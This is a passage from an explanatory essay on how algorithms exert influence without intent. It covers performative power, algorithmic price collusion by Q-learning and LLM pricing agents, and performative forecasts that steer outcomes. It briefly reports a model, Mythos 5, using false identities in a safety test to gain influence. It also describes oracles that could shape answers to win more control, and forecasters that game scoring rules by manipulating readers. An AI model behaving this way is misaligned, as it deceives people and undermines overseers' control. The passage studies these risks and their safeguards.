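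An investigator can estimate a firm's performative power without knowing what the firm wants, how its algorithm works, or whether it achieves its aims. Hardt and colleagues suggest starting with the order in which a platform displays items. Suppose 40% of users watch a video in first place, but only 25% would watch it in second place. If the platform could swap the top two videos for everyone, and what one user sees doesn't affect what others watch, then its performative power is at least 0.15, measured as a change in the probability of watching. It could be higher, because another change to the algorithm might have a larger effect.

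The measure describes what a firm could do, so a platform that never changes its algorithm may have a great deal of performative power without using it. Hardt and colleagues show how this power affects a firm's incentives. A firm that wants accurate predictions can learn from how people behave now, and it can also steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They prove that steering can reduce the firm's average error by at most 4LP, where P is the firm's performative power and L is the most that the error can change for each unit of change in the data. A firm with almost no performative power therefore has almost nothing to gain from steering, so a firm's position can determine whether steering is worth adopting as an aim.

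They also analyse a simple market in which people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision. Say a recommendation is worth $100 to a video maker, who could earn $70 elsewhere. She will spend at most $30 on changing her videos to suit the algorithm, which limits the platform's power over her. A monopoly has the most power if it can tailor its decisions to each person. If two firms offer perfect substitutes and people pick the better offer, each firm's power can fall to zero. Real users often can't switch easily, because their contacts or their audience are on one platform. If many firms act together, their combined power equals that of a monopoly.

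### Agency in systems and in society

Critch warns against treating his processes as agents because he thinks the confusion would outweigh the benefit. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, by researchers at IBM, instead looks for agency in the larger system, which may include several language models, their tools and the people who use them. To count as an agent in the paper, a system must choose actions that serve an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A language model alone learns correlations between prompts and responses, which the paper ranks below knowing what an action will cause. Once the model can act through tools, observe the results and exchange information with other models, the larger system may have abilities that none of its parts has.

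If this is right, testing each model separately will miss some of what the system can do, as the researchers warn. But they present it as a position to be developed, and a larger system isn't necessarily an agent. The market of random bidders achieves something none of its traders is trying to achieve, but it fails the third requirement. If the auctioneer began to favour the lowest bids, goods would tend to go to the wrong buyers, and nothing in the market would correct this.

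Timaite and Castelle treat agency as a social status. They borrow from linguistic anthropology the idea that it has two sides, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility includes controlling one's behaviour and anticipating how others will react. Accountability includes being open to praise or blame and having rights and duties. They compare six definitions of software agents from the 1990s. All six include some control over behaviour, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any form of accountability. To test whether people treat today's AI systems as agents, they ask whether anyone would give an AI system a gift and expect something in return.

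Their practical example is the self-driving car. California has granted and withdrawn permission for such cars to operate on its roads. Withdrawing a permit can end a car's influence on traffic overnight without changing its software, so an institution can clearly give a system the position from which it acts. It doesn't follow that the institution also gives it the capacity to act, since someone who drives after losing their licence is still driving.

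Timaite and Castelle also argue that granting AI systems legal personhood would enable "agency washing", their term for companies' use of the agent label to avoid liability. They give a good reason to expect companies to shift blame this way, but they don't measure how often companies succeed. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) also treats large models as social technologies rather than mainly as agents, and compares them with earlier information systems.

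### Explaining influence or moving it elsewhere

A defender of the standard theory of action could reply that these examples only move the intention from the systems to the people behind them. Somebody designed the auction, chose the order of the videos and installed the forecaster in a million cars. Perhaps the effects that seemed to need no aims were due to the aims of these people.

Gode and Sunder wrote the rule that cancelled old offers, so they were among the causes of its effects. But they adopted it to keep their software simple, and when the market turned out to be 99% efficient, they suspected a bug. Their intentions explain why the rule existed, but not the effects it had. Other rules may have had no designer. Sunder suggests that double auctions may have evolved because they helped the societies that used them.

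The view explains something that intentions leave out, but it explains less about the direction of an effect. Performative power is the same for a platform that could add ten minutes to everyone's political viewing and for one that could only take ten minutes away. To predict which way a platform will push its users, we need to know what its algorithm optimises, or at least how it ranks videos. Similarly, if we know that a traffic forecaster runs in a million cars, we can predict that its mistakes will matter, but not which road they will congest.

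A system's position is also harder to separate from its goals when the system can change that position. The random bidder stays where its owner puts it, but Mythos 5 lacked a trusted contributor's influence during its safety test and tried to gain it by using false identities. A system without that goal might not use false identities, and there might then be no influence to explain.

Even in the market of random bidders, the rules account for only part of what traders care about. Efficiency measures the total gain, not how it is divided. When the buyer who values a unit at $10 trades with the seller whose cost is $4, the total gain is $6 whether the price is $7 or $9. If a seller's program learned to keep the price at $9 instead of $7, the market would remain perfectly efficient, but the buyer would pay $2 more per unit.

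## Can programs raise prices without aiming to collude?

A seller can't usually keep a price at $9 if a rival will sell at $7. High prices last only if rivals keep theirs high too, which they may do by agreement. With pricing programs, rivals' prices might also rise together and stay high without the programs or their owners aiming at this. The views of agency differ on whether to expect it. If unplanned results come from chance and error, as *AI Narrative Breakdown* maintains, it would be surprising for them to keep pushing prices in the same direction, but less so if influence can come from a process.

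### Measuring the distance from competition

Economists who simulate markets often measure the outcome with a profit index:

> Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what sellers earn when each charges the price that is best for it, given the others' prices. Monopoly profit is what they would earn if they set their prices together to maximize their total profit. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly.

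Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gives the benchmarks for a simulated market of four firms whose products cost 1 to make. Each firm charges 1.33 and earns 0.08 per round under competition, and charges 2.05 and earns 0.20 under monopoly pricing. If all four charge 2.05 and one then cuts its price to 1.50, its profit rises to 0.34 and the other three firms' profits fall to 0.08 each. The average profit is then 0.145, so the index is (0.145 − 0.08) / (0.20 − 0.08), or a little over 0.5. High prices are hard to keep up because a firm can earn more by cutting its price, 70% more in this case.

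The index can be low even when prices are high. If prices rise far above the monopoly level, customers stop buying, profits collapse and the index can become negative.

### Learned punishment

The best-known simulation is from 2020, when Emilio Calvano and three other economists published *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They had two programs set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an entry, Q(s, a), for every situation s and every price a. The situation might be the prices that both sellers charged in the last round. The entry estimates what the program will earn, now and later, if it charges that price in that situation. After each round the program updates one entry:

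> new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + γ × best Q in the next situation)

The number α determines how quickly new results replace old ones, and γ determines how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries one at random.

The filling station's price-setter has so far recorded only the immediate profit from each price. A Q-learning program also takes into account the situation that its price leads to, which makes punishment possible. Suppose two stations earn €100 a day each when both charge €1.75, and €80 each when both charge €1.70. A station that undercuts the other earns €130 that day, but both then charge €1.70 for two days before returning to €1.75. With γ at 0.9, undercutting is worth 130 + 72 + 65, or about €267, over the three days, while holding the price is worth 100 + 90 + 81, or €271. The program's table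 will therefore come to show a higher value for holding. If the low prices lasted only one day, undercutting would be worth more.

According to Lee's summary of the 2020 study, its programs learned to respond in this way, punishing a price cut and then returning to the high price, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had programmed the punishment. But Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) point out in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that the result depends on a careful choice of γ, the rate of random experiments and what the program remembers. They also note that Q-learning needs long and costly training and that simpler pricing methods outperform it, so it is unclear how many firms use anything like it.

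It is also not clearly an unintended effect. By Ward and colleagues' test, the program intends the rival's high price, because if that price were guaranteed, undercutting would bring in €130 every day and the program would have no reason not to do it. A defender of the standard theory of action would instead look for a person who intended the high price.

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) look for that person among the designers. In their simulated market, two Q-learning programs choose among seven prices, and the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Each designer chooses α, γ and the rate of random experiments from ten possible values each, which gives a thousand settings per designer and a million pairs. The researchers ran every pair 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each, and scored the designers by their average profit over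 all the rounds.

Carissimo and colleagues found only one pair of settings at which neither designer could gain by changing alone. At these settings, both programs pick a random price about 28% of the time, and prices are erratic and only slightly above the competitive level. The steady high prices in earlier studies came from programs that were set to experiment a lot at first and then gradually stop. A designer who cared only about their own score would not have chosen those settings. The researchers conclude that steady high prices require designers to coordinate their settings, which they regard as explicit collusion.

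The simulations show that the settings matter a great deal, but not that designers who choose the "wrong" ones have coordinated. Two designers might independently phase out experiments because a textbook recommends it or because they bought the same tool. The score also counts the profit a program loses while learning. A firm that trained its program in a simulator would avoid most of that loss and might prefer different settings. Carissimo and colleagues think such training is unrealistic, because finding out what customers will pay requires trying prices on actual customers. They have a better case against platforms that supply pricing programs to all their sellers, since such a platform can choose every seller's settings at once and may profit from high prices.

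### Leaving out the rival's price

Some pricing programs have no means of punishing anyone. Baek, Farias and Wu studied a much simpler method, in which each firm fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales and charges whatever price the line predicts will be most profitable. The line leaves out the rival's price, perhaps because the firm can't observe it or wants to keep things simple.

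In their main example there are two firms with no production costs. A firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells, on average,

> q = 1 − p + ½r

The competitive price is ⅔ and the monopoly price is 1. Suppose first that the rival's price has varied around ⅔ independently of the firm's own price. The firm's data will then lie around the line q = 4/3 − p. The price that maximises p × q on that line is ⅔, so the firm arrives at the competitive price even though it has left out its rival.

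Suppose that the two prices have always moved together, so that r = p. The data will lie around q = 1 − ½p. Customers seem only half as sensitive to price as they are, because whenever the firm raised its price, the only alternative became more expensive too. The most profitable price on this line is 1, the monopoly price. The line correctly describes what happened when both prices changed, but not what would happen if the firm changed its price alone. With both firms charging 1, each earns 0.5. Either could earn 0.5625 by cutting its own price to 0.75, but neither has data that would show this.

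The two prices come to move together even if the firms begin independently. Suppose each firm starts by trying random prices that average 0.5. Its first fitted line leads it to charge about 0.625, the best price against a rival that charges 0.5. Both firms therefore raise their prices at about the same time, and each firm's records now contain a period when both prices were low and one when both were higher. This makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are, so both firms raise their prices again, which strengthens the pattern. Baek and colleagues proved that the joint movement sustains itself: once both prices are above their own past averages, neither can be the first to drop back below.

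If both firms start from the same average price, with very little random variation, and have enough time, those that start between ⅔ and 1 stay roughly where they are, while those that start below ⅔ climb all the way to 1. The firms with the lowest starting prices therefore end up with the highest. In 2,500 simulated runs that started at an average of 0.66, just below the competitive price, about a quarter stayed near that price and the rest ended up close to the monopoly price. If the firms start from different averages, prices still end up above the competitive level for at least a quarter of the possible pairs of averages, whatever the details of demand.

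The researchers also simulated Boston's rental market, using 801 representative rentals, each priced as if by a separate firm, and a more realistic model of how tenants choose. In this model, monopoly rents were about 25% above competitive rents. After 50 rounds of experiments and 450 rounds of fitted prices, the median rent was above the competitive level for most of the starting points they tried. Much of the rise came early, with rents already above the competitive level after five rounds of fitted prices. But the researchers assumed that Boston's observed rents were competitive, so the simulation shows what this pricing method could do in a market like Boston's and can't be used to judge whether actual rents there are too high.

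This is a much better example of an effect that nothing aimed at. The firm's calculation does not include the rival's price, so guaranteeing that price would not change the calculation. It is fair to call the high price an error, since each firm could earn more by undercutting, but we can work out from the demand formula which way the error will push prices. Attributing the high price to "chance and error" therefore does not explain why the error raises prices, which is what customers would want to know.

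### Do the high prices last?

In *Should Demand Models Incorporate Competitor Prices?*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) are more sceptical. They also study sellers that fit lines to past sales, but theirs can keep making small random changes to their prices. "Oblivious" sellers leave out rivals' prices, while "informed" sellers include them.

If oblivious sellers experiment less and less, the outcome can vary widely. Of three simulated runs of 10,000 rounds with the same rules, one ended near the competitive price, one near the monopoly price, and one at no clear level. Most runs settled above the competitive price when both sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate, but clustered around it when one seller experimented much more than the other. When all sellers kept experimenting at a steady rate, prices converged to the competitive level, because the independent variation in each seller's price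 eventually outweighed the joint movement that had misled them.

Wu and Zeevi argue that each oblivious seller has a reason to keep experimenting, and to experiment more than its rivals. The seller that varies its price the most gets accurate information about its customers and can charge the best price against its rivals, while the others keep making mistakes. But experiments cost money, and a seller can avoid most of that cost by including its rivals' prices in its model. In markets with both kinds of seller, these informed sellers earn more. Wu and Zeevi therefore expect sellers to become informed, which brings prices down to the competitive level. They describe the high prices that oblivious sellers sometimes reach as "failures to learn" rather than collusion.

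The strength of this pressure depends on the cost of experimenting, which can be small. In one simulated market, competition brings each seller about 2.44 per round. A seller that keeps randomly raising or lowering its price by 0.1 loses 0.01 per round, less than half a per cent of its revenue. A shop owner might not notice that loss, let alone replace the pricing software because of it.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The firms in Baek and colleagues' paper experiment only at the beginning, and Wu and Zeevi accept that prices can settle at a high level when experiments fade out. Neither paper has data on the deciding factor, which is whether real firms keep varying their prices independently of one another.

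### Trading programs that learn to be cautious

A learning error can also raise the profits of traders in a financial market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several trading programs receive an asset's true value in each period, while the other participants don't know it. "Noise traders" buy and sell for unrelated reasons, some investors respond only to the price, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders. If the asset is worth more than people expect, a program can profit by buying it. But the more the programs buy, the closer the price gets to the true value and the less each program earns per unit. As a group they would do best by placing small orders, although each could gain by placing a larger order while the others kept theirs small.

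The programs used Q-learning and remembered only the previous period's price and value. In quiet markets they learned to punish, much as the 2020 price-setters did. If the price moved too far from its usual level, all of them traded aggressively for a while. In noisy markets they did not learn to punish, and the researchers proved that the threat of punishment couldn't restrain even perfectly rational traders there. The programs still earned more than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

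The effect depends on the order in which good and bad luck arrive. Suppose a large order earns 30 or loses 6 with equal probability, and a small order earns 14 or 6 with equal probability. The large order is better on average, earning 12 against 10. Suppose also that α is 0.5 and the program ignores future profits. If its estimate for the large order is 12, a single loss reduces that estimate to 3. Its estimate for the small order stays between 6 and 14, so the program switches to small orders. Unless it experiments with large orders again, it will never get the results that would correct its low estimate for them. The program recovers from bad luck with a small order, because it keeps placing small orders and later results raise the estimate again. Good luck with a large order only postpones the switch, since the program keeps placing large orders until a loss comes.

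All the programs make this mistake in the same direction because larger orders are always riskier. They all trade cautiously as a result, so the price reflects less of what they know and their profits rise at the expense of the other participants. With α at 0.1, the first loss in the example would reduce the estimate only to 10.2, and the program would keep placing large orders. Dou and colleagues found the same tendency in their simulations, where programs that forgot old results faster earned higher profits.

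Punishment and learning error also respond differently to changes in the market, which could help an investigator tell them apart. More noise makes punishment less effective but the learning error worse. Giving future profits more weight strengthens punishment but hardly affects the error.

The simulated traders all ran the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this uniformity helps to produce both effects but isn't necessary, and they think it is realistic because trading firms often build on similar models. When the researchers also let the programs choose how sophisticated their own learning was, the programs often settled on the cruder version, even though any one of them could have earned more by upgrading alone. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept and don't estimate how much such programs cost other investors in real markets.

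### What counts as collusion?

According to the abstract of the trading paper, the programs sustain collusive profits "without agreement, communication, or intent". In the Bloomberg Law column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) found this absurd. To collude is to have a secret agreement, and the word implies wrongdoing, so Brown asked how there could be collusion without agreement or intent. Brown also counted 322 uses of "collusion" and related words in the paper's 44 pages.

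Brown is right about the ordinary meaning of "collusion". Some economists use it more broadly, for sellers who keep prices high through rewards and punishments, even if they never agreed to. The 2020 price-setters collude in this broader sense. The cautious traders in the noisy market neither agree nor punish, so "collusion" is a poor name for what they do. But the objection concerns only the name, and other investors still lose money if the programs earn more than they would under competition.

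Researchers who accept the broader meaning still disagree about what counts as collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025) describes two sellers, one of which draws its prices from a fixed distribution that includes many high prices. The other uses a standard learning algorithm to find the best reply. Both earn a good share of monopoly profit, although competition would leave them with almost none. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that this is not collusion, because collusion requires both parties to be complicit. Only the first seller is behaving non-competitively, since the second is doing what a competitive seller should do. Hartline thinks regulators should also deal with sellers like the first, even if they are merely naive.

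We can judge whether a seller is competitive in this sense without knowing anyone's intentions. Under one standard, called "no swap regret", a seller passes if it could not have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged it, with its rivals' prices unchanged. The two firms that charge 1 in Baek and colleagues' example fail this test, since each could have earned 0.5625 instead of 0.5 by charging 0.75. A filling station that holds its price for fear of punishment also fails, because undercutting would have earned €130 on any given day. The test therefore doesn't distinguish a successful strategy from an honest mistake, which is a weakness for assigning blame but an advantage for protecting customers.

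Another proposal is to stop pricing programs from passing information to each other, even indirectly through their prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that this would backfire. They proved that, in some games, a broad class of learning algorithms can't make full use of past results without producing patterns of play valuable to the players. A rule against all such information would therefore also prohibit programs that learn to compete. Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers, for example, can reach the competitive price without constant experiments because they watch their rivals' prices.

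### Language models that set prices

A shop could put a language model in charge of its prices without first training it in that particular market. In 2024, Fish and colleagues had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market with two firms. The agents soon reached prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above.

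Lee's study of October 2026 used the four-firm market described above, with inexpensive models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and the Chinese company DeepSeek as the agents. Lee instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without mentioning rivals' strategies or coordination. In every round the agent saw the last 20 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and it could leave itself a short plan and a short note on what it had learned. The agents couldn't communicate. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, and measured the outcome over the last 50 rounds.

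| Models running the four firms | Profit index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT markets had the lowest index and the highest prices. In most runs, prices drifted well above the monopoly level of 2.05, so customers were worse off than they would have been under a cartel, and the firms also earned little.

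The high prices in the Gemini and Claude markets owed a lot to the models' opening prices. Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 in every run and Claude at exactly 2.50, both far above the monopoly price. They then lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and largely stopped. After that, when a rival undercut a firm, the firm lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time in the Gemini markets and 18% in the Claude markets. The firms mostly left their prices unchanged instead of strictly punishing undercutting.

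Lee also found that the firms that kept prices up benefited less from the high prices than their rivals did. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini.

The agents' notes don't reliably show whether they were aiming at high prices. The Gemini and Claude firms used words like "cooperate" or "coordinate" in their notes about half the time, and "collude" or "collusion" more than a fifth of the time. But the notes were often wrong about what was happening. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price, yet the agents described this as tacit collusion. In four runs the Gemini firms got stuck at 3.00, where each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, and called it a stable cooperative equilibrium.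 Lee treats the notes as descriptions, not as evidence of why the agents chose their prices, because a model's stated reasons may differ from the process that produced its answer.

Seven of the eleven combinations that Lee tested mixed different models, and on average these mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the single-model markets. Only the market with one firm using each model was clearly less collusive. The ranking of the models is unlikely to last, since Lee used a single set of instructions and the cheapest versions of the models, with reasoning set to the minimum. More capable models might price quite differently.

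### Back to the petrol stations

In a simulation, researchers know exactly how demand works and can calculate the competitive price. They also choose the programs, which usually compete under the same rules for hundreds or thousands of rounds, with no owner stepping in and no new competitor entering the market. Outside the laboratory, nobody has this information. Carissimo and colleagues say the greatest limitation of their work is not knowing which pricing algorithms companies use. Simulations can therefore show that a mechanism is possible and which conditions it needs, but not how common it is or how much it costs customers.

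Field studies have the opposite problem, because they measure real prices but can't show how the programs set them. In the German study of filling stations, margins were higher only where all the local stations had adopted the software. If the software had raised margins only by working out how much drivers were willing to pay, a station that adopted it alone should have gained something too. The lack of any such gain suggests that the programs influenced each other.

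Researchers disagree about how strong the field evidence is. Lee calls it "substantial" and mentions pricing patterns on Amazon that look like tacit collusion. Wu and Zeevi call it sparse and say that the studies of Amazon and the petrol market consider simplified settings. There are few field studies compared with simulations, but the German result is hard to dismiss because it concerns what people actually paid for petrol.

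Higher margins only where both stations use pricing programs don't show which mechanism was at work. Two programs that had learned to punish each other would produce this pattern, but so could two programs that had misestimated customer demand because their prices moved together. To distinguish these, an investigator would have to know what a station would have earned by cutting its price, given how the other station's program would have responded. If the cut would have been profitable, the high price was a mistake. Otherwise, the program had learned not to cut its price. The stations' sales records can't settle this unless one of the programs happened to try such a cut.

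## What changes when a system learns its own effect

A petrol station's pricing program that has never undercut its rival has no data on what undercutting would earn. Some systems do learn what their own outputs cause, and they may then behave differently even if nobody changes their objective. To see this with forecasters, we can give two of them the same objective, accuracy, and let only one take account of its own effect. Both influence what happens, and comparing them shows what taking account of that effect adds.

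### A forecast of a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that customers will rush to empty a certain kind of bank. A higher number frightens more readers into withdrawing their money, so the published forecast p affects the true probability q:

> q = 0.2 + 0.6p

Without a published forecast, the risk of a bank run is 0.2. The newspaper's forecaster learned from years in which nobody published forecasts, so it starts by printing 0.2, and the risk rises to 0.32. Its makers refit it to the new outcomes and it prints 0.32, which raises the risk to 0.39. Each refit closes 40% of the remaining gap to 0.5, where the process stops because a forecast of 0.5 produces a risk of 0.5. The forecaster has more than doubled the risk of a run, although no step of its training took the effect of its forecasts into account. It also looks perfectly calibrated, since half of the banks it gives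 a 50% risk suffer a run.

Economists have worried about such performative predictions, which change the outcomes they predict, for about a century. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that forecasters can account for a forecast's own effect. A square graph can show why, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side. If the outcome never jumps as the forecast changes, the line relating them runs unbroken from the left edge to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. This is a fixed point, a forecast that comes true once people have read it.

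Refitting doesn't always lead to a fixed point. It does in the bank example, because a change in the forecast moves the risk by only 0.6 times as much. If readers overreacted and the risk moved more than the forecast, each refit would move the forecast further from the fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a model that has settled at a fixed point to an echo chamber, because the data it helps to produce are always consistent with it.

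There may also be several fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would come true for the same bank. Under the paper's formula, a refitted forecaster that starts slightly below 60% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts slightly above drifts up to 90%. Whether the bank survives may then depend on the first forecast.

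### Steering towards an easier question

Now give the newspaper a forecaster that knows the formula and chooses p to minimise its expected squared error. A run counts as 1 and no run as 0, so the expected loss is

> q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this split to explain what goes wrong. The term (p − q)² measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the outcome is. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the first term, but one with influence can also reduce the second by making the outcome more predictable. In the bank example, the loss is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p). The only honest forecast, 0.5, therefore gets the worst possible score, 0.25, while a forecast of 0 or 1 gets 0.20.

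A forecaster that maximises its score will therefore report 0 or 1. If it reports 0, a bank run happens 20% of the time, and if it reports 1, a run happens 80% of the time. Both reports are off by 20 percentage points and earn the same score, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer reporting 0, even though that makes a run less likely.

Both forecasters have influence, but only the second steers people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. By Kenton and colleagues' proposed test for agents, both have low error as their goal, if we count the first together with its refitting. For the second, readers' behaviour has become a means to that goal.

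Readers' reactions determine the refitted forecaster's final forecast, so it would be 0.5 under any scoring rule that normally rewards honesty. The steering forecaster reports whatever forecast scores best, so changing the rule changes its forecast. For example, under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than squared error does, the steering forecaster would report about 17% or 83%, and the actual risk would be about 30% or 70%.

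### When scoring rules reward steering

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting what it believes. Squared error and the logarithmic score both qualify, but the guarantee assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when forecasts do affect outcomes, every strictly proper rule fails in some cases, even if only one honest forecast exists. They also found that if people's reactions are drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that an honest forecast gets the best score is zero, excluding forecasts that rule out some outcome.

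*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies reactions like those in the bank example, where the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. A forecaster then scores better by overstating a risk whose honest value is above 50% and understating one whose honest value is below 50%. For example, if readers react much less than in the bank example, so that q = 0.24 + 0.2p, the honest forecast is 30%, but a forecast of about 23% gets the best score, and the resulting risk is about 29%.

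Chan also considered elections in which a near-certain forecast leads the favourite's supporters to stay at home. In that case the forecaster has an incentive to sound less certain, so readers can't correct for the bias unless they know how people react to the forecast.

The errors can be large. The results of Oesterheld and colleagues imply that, with squared error and two possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast can differ from the true probability by up to half the strength of the reaction. In the bank example, that limit is 30 percentage points and the actual error is 20. They also simulated 948 random reactions with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring list of probabilities and the true one averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. These were toy examples that assumed a forecaster knows its effect exactly.

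Ordinary training doesn't produce such a forecaster directly, because it treats the outcomes in the data as given. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways steering could arise anyway. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might later optimize for accuracy in a setting where it has information about its own influence. Developers might also train models by a method that doesn't hold outcomes fixed, or choose among finished models by their results.

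Selection by results needs no calculation inside the model. In population-based training, developers train several copies of a model side by side and periodically replace the worst with copies of the best. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) warns that switching to this method can reveal an incentive that ordinary training had hidden. If several copies of the newspaper's forecaster each had their own readers, those that happened to print 0 or 1 would have the lowest errors, and the developers would keep copying them. The paper's countermeasure worked in simple tests but not in simulated content recommendation.

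### Systems that only answer questions

Steering would matter most in a very capable forecaster. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building powerful AI as an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions, because it might be safer than one that acts. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out that answers have effects too. An oracle that seeks reward could choose an answer because it will persuade people to give the oracle more control.

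Their main remedy is the counterfactual oracle. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic process later compares the answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. Because the oracle is never rewarded when people read its answer, it has no incentive to influence them, and its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

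In the bank example, a counterfactual oracle would report 20%. It wouldn't be steering, but it would be wrong, because the risk rises to 32% once the newspaper prints its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the network published a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 in silence therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden answers but not on the published ones. (An accurate public forecast did exist. If the network had announced 10.5, the company would have earned 10.5.)

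People sometimes want this kind of inaccuracy. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a warning about a future risk should defeat itself. For example, an oracle might describe the flood that will come if nobody reads its answer. The answer serves its purpose if the town then builds a dyke.

The design also has practical drawbacks. If we ask whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to carry out the treatment even when the answer stays hidden, or there will be no result to score the answer against. People also have to avoid asking a second oracle the same question after a hidden answer, since the first might then predict a world in which people have read the second one's reply.

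Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which may choose only from a short list of answers that its users consider safe. This limits the harm an answer can do but leaves some incentive to steer events, because the oracle receives its reward after people have read the answer. If it predicts which share will rise most next week, investors may buy that share and make the prediction come true.

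### Changing the question or the score

Another way to deal with influence is to forecast the outcome of each decision people might make. Boeken and colleagues imagine a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast risk of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%, and suppose that distancing always prevents the outbreak. No single forecast can then be right. Simon's argument doesn't apply, because the policy changes abruptly at 50%. A forecaster can still correctly predict an outbreak without distancing and none with it, if the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision.

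But the forecaster may now gain by influencing the decision. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a user chooses between two options, say projects with a 50% and a 25% chance of success, by picking the one with the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the user picks the better project and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better project has only a 20% chance, the user picks the worse one and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The forecast for the chosen project is accurate, and nobody finds out how the other would have gone. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this kind of problem in general.

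One solution is to reward the forecaster for how well the decision turns out for the user. That requires users to specify what they value, which Hudson regards as one of the hard parts of making AI safe. Hudson instead proposes having two or more forecasters compete, scoring each by how far it beats the others. Steering the user towards a more predictable project improves every forecaster's accuracy equally, so it doesn't help any of them win. If a forecaster misleads the user about which project is best, a rival can win by reporting accurately. Hudson proved that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition removes the incentive to steer the user while letting the user reliably take the best option.

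Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight possible actions. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the actions the user took but less accurate across all eight, and the user's benefit soon stopped growing. Models trained against copies of themselves avoided this, and competition also reduced steering that a model had already learned. The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same facts, which is seldom true of rival forecasters in the real world.

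Users could also score only the forecaster's own error, (p − q)², and leave out how predictable the outcome was. The honest forecast in the bank example would then have a loss of 0, and a forecast of 0 or 1 a loss of 0.04. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate this error from outcomes. The estimate needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions, so it can't be used for a forecast about an unrepeatable event. Scoring this way also wouldn't protect the bank with three fixed points, because an honest forecast of 90% scores as well as an honest forecast of 10%.

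The remaining proposals are less practical. Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best report as close to honesty as we like when there are two outcomes, and proved that no rule can do this for three or more. But under their rules, an expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. Chan suggests paying experts a flat fee and penalizing those whom an audit catches misreporting, but doesn't see how to penalize an algorithm this way.

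The simplest safeguard may be to keep treating outcomes as given during training, as the newspaper's refitting did. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, and that prediction markets come close if each trader is small. But this procedure does not favour the fixed point at which the bank survives.

### A trading program that moves its own market

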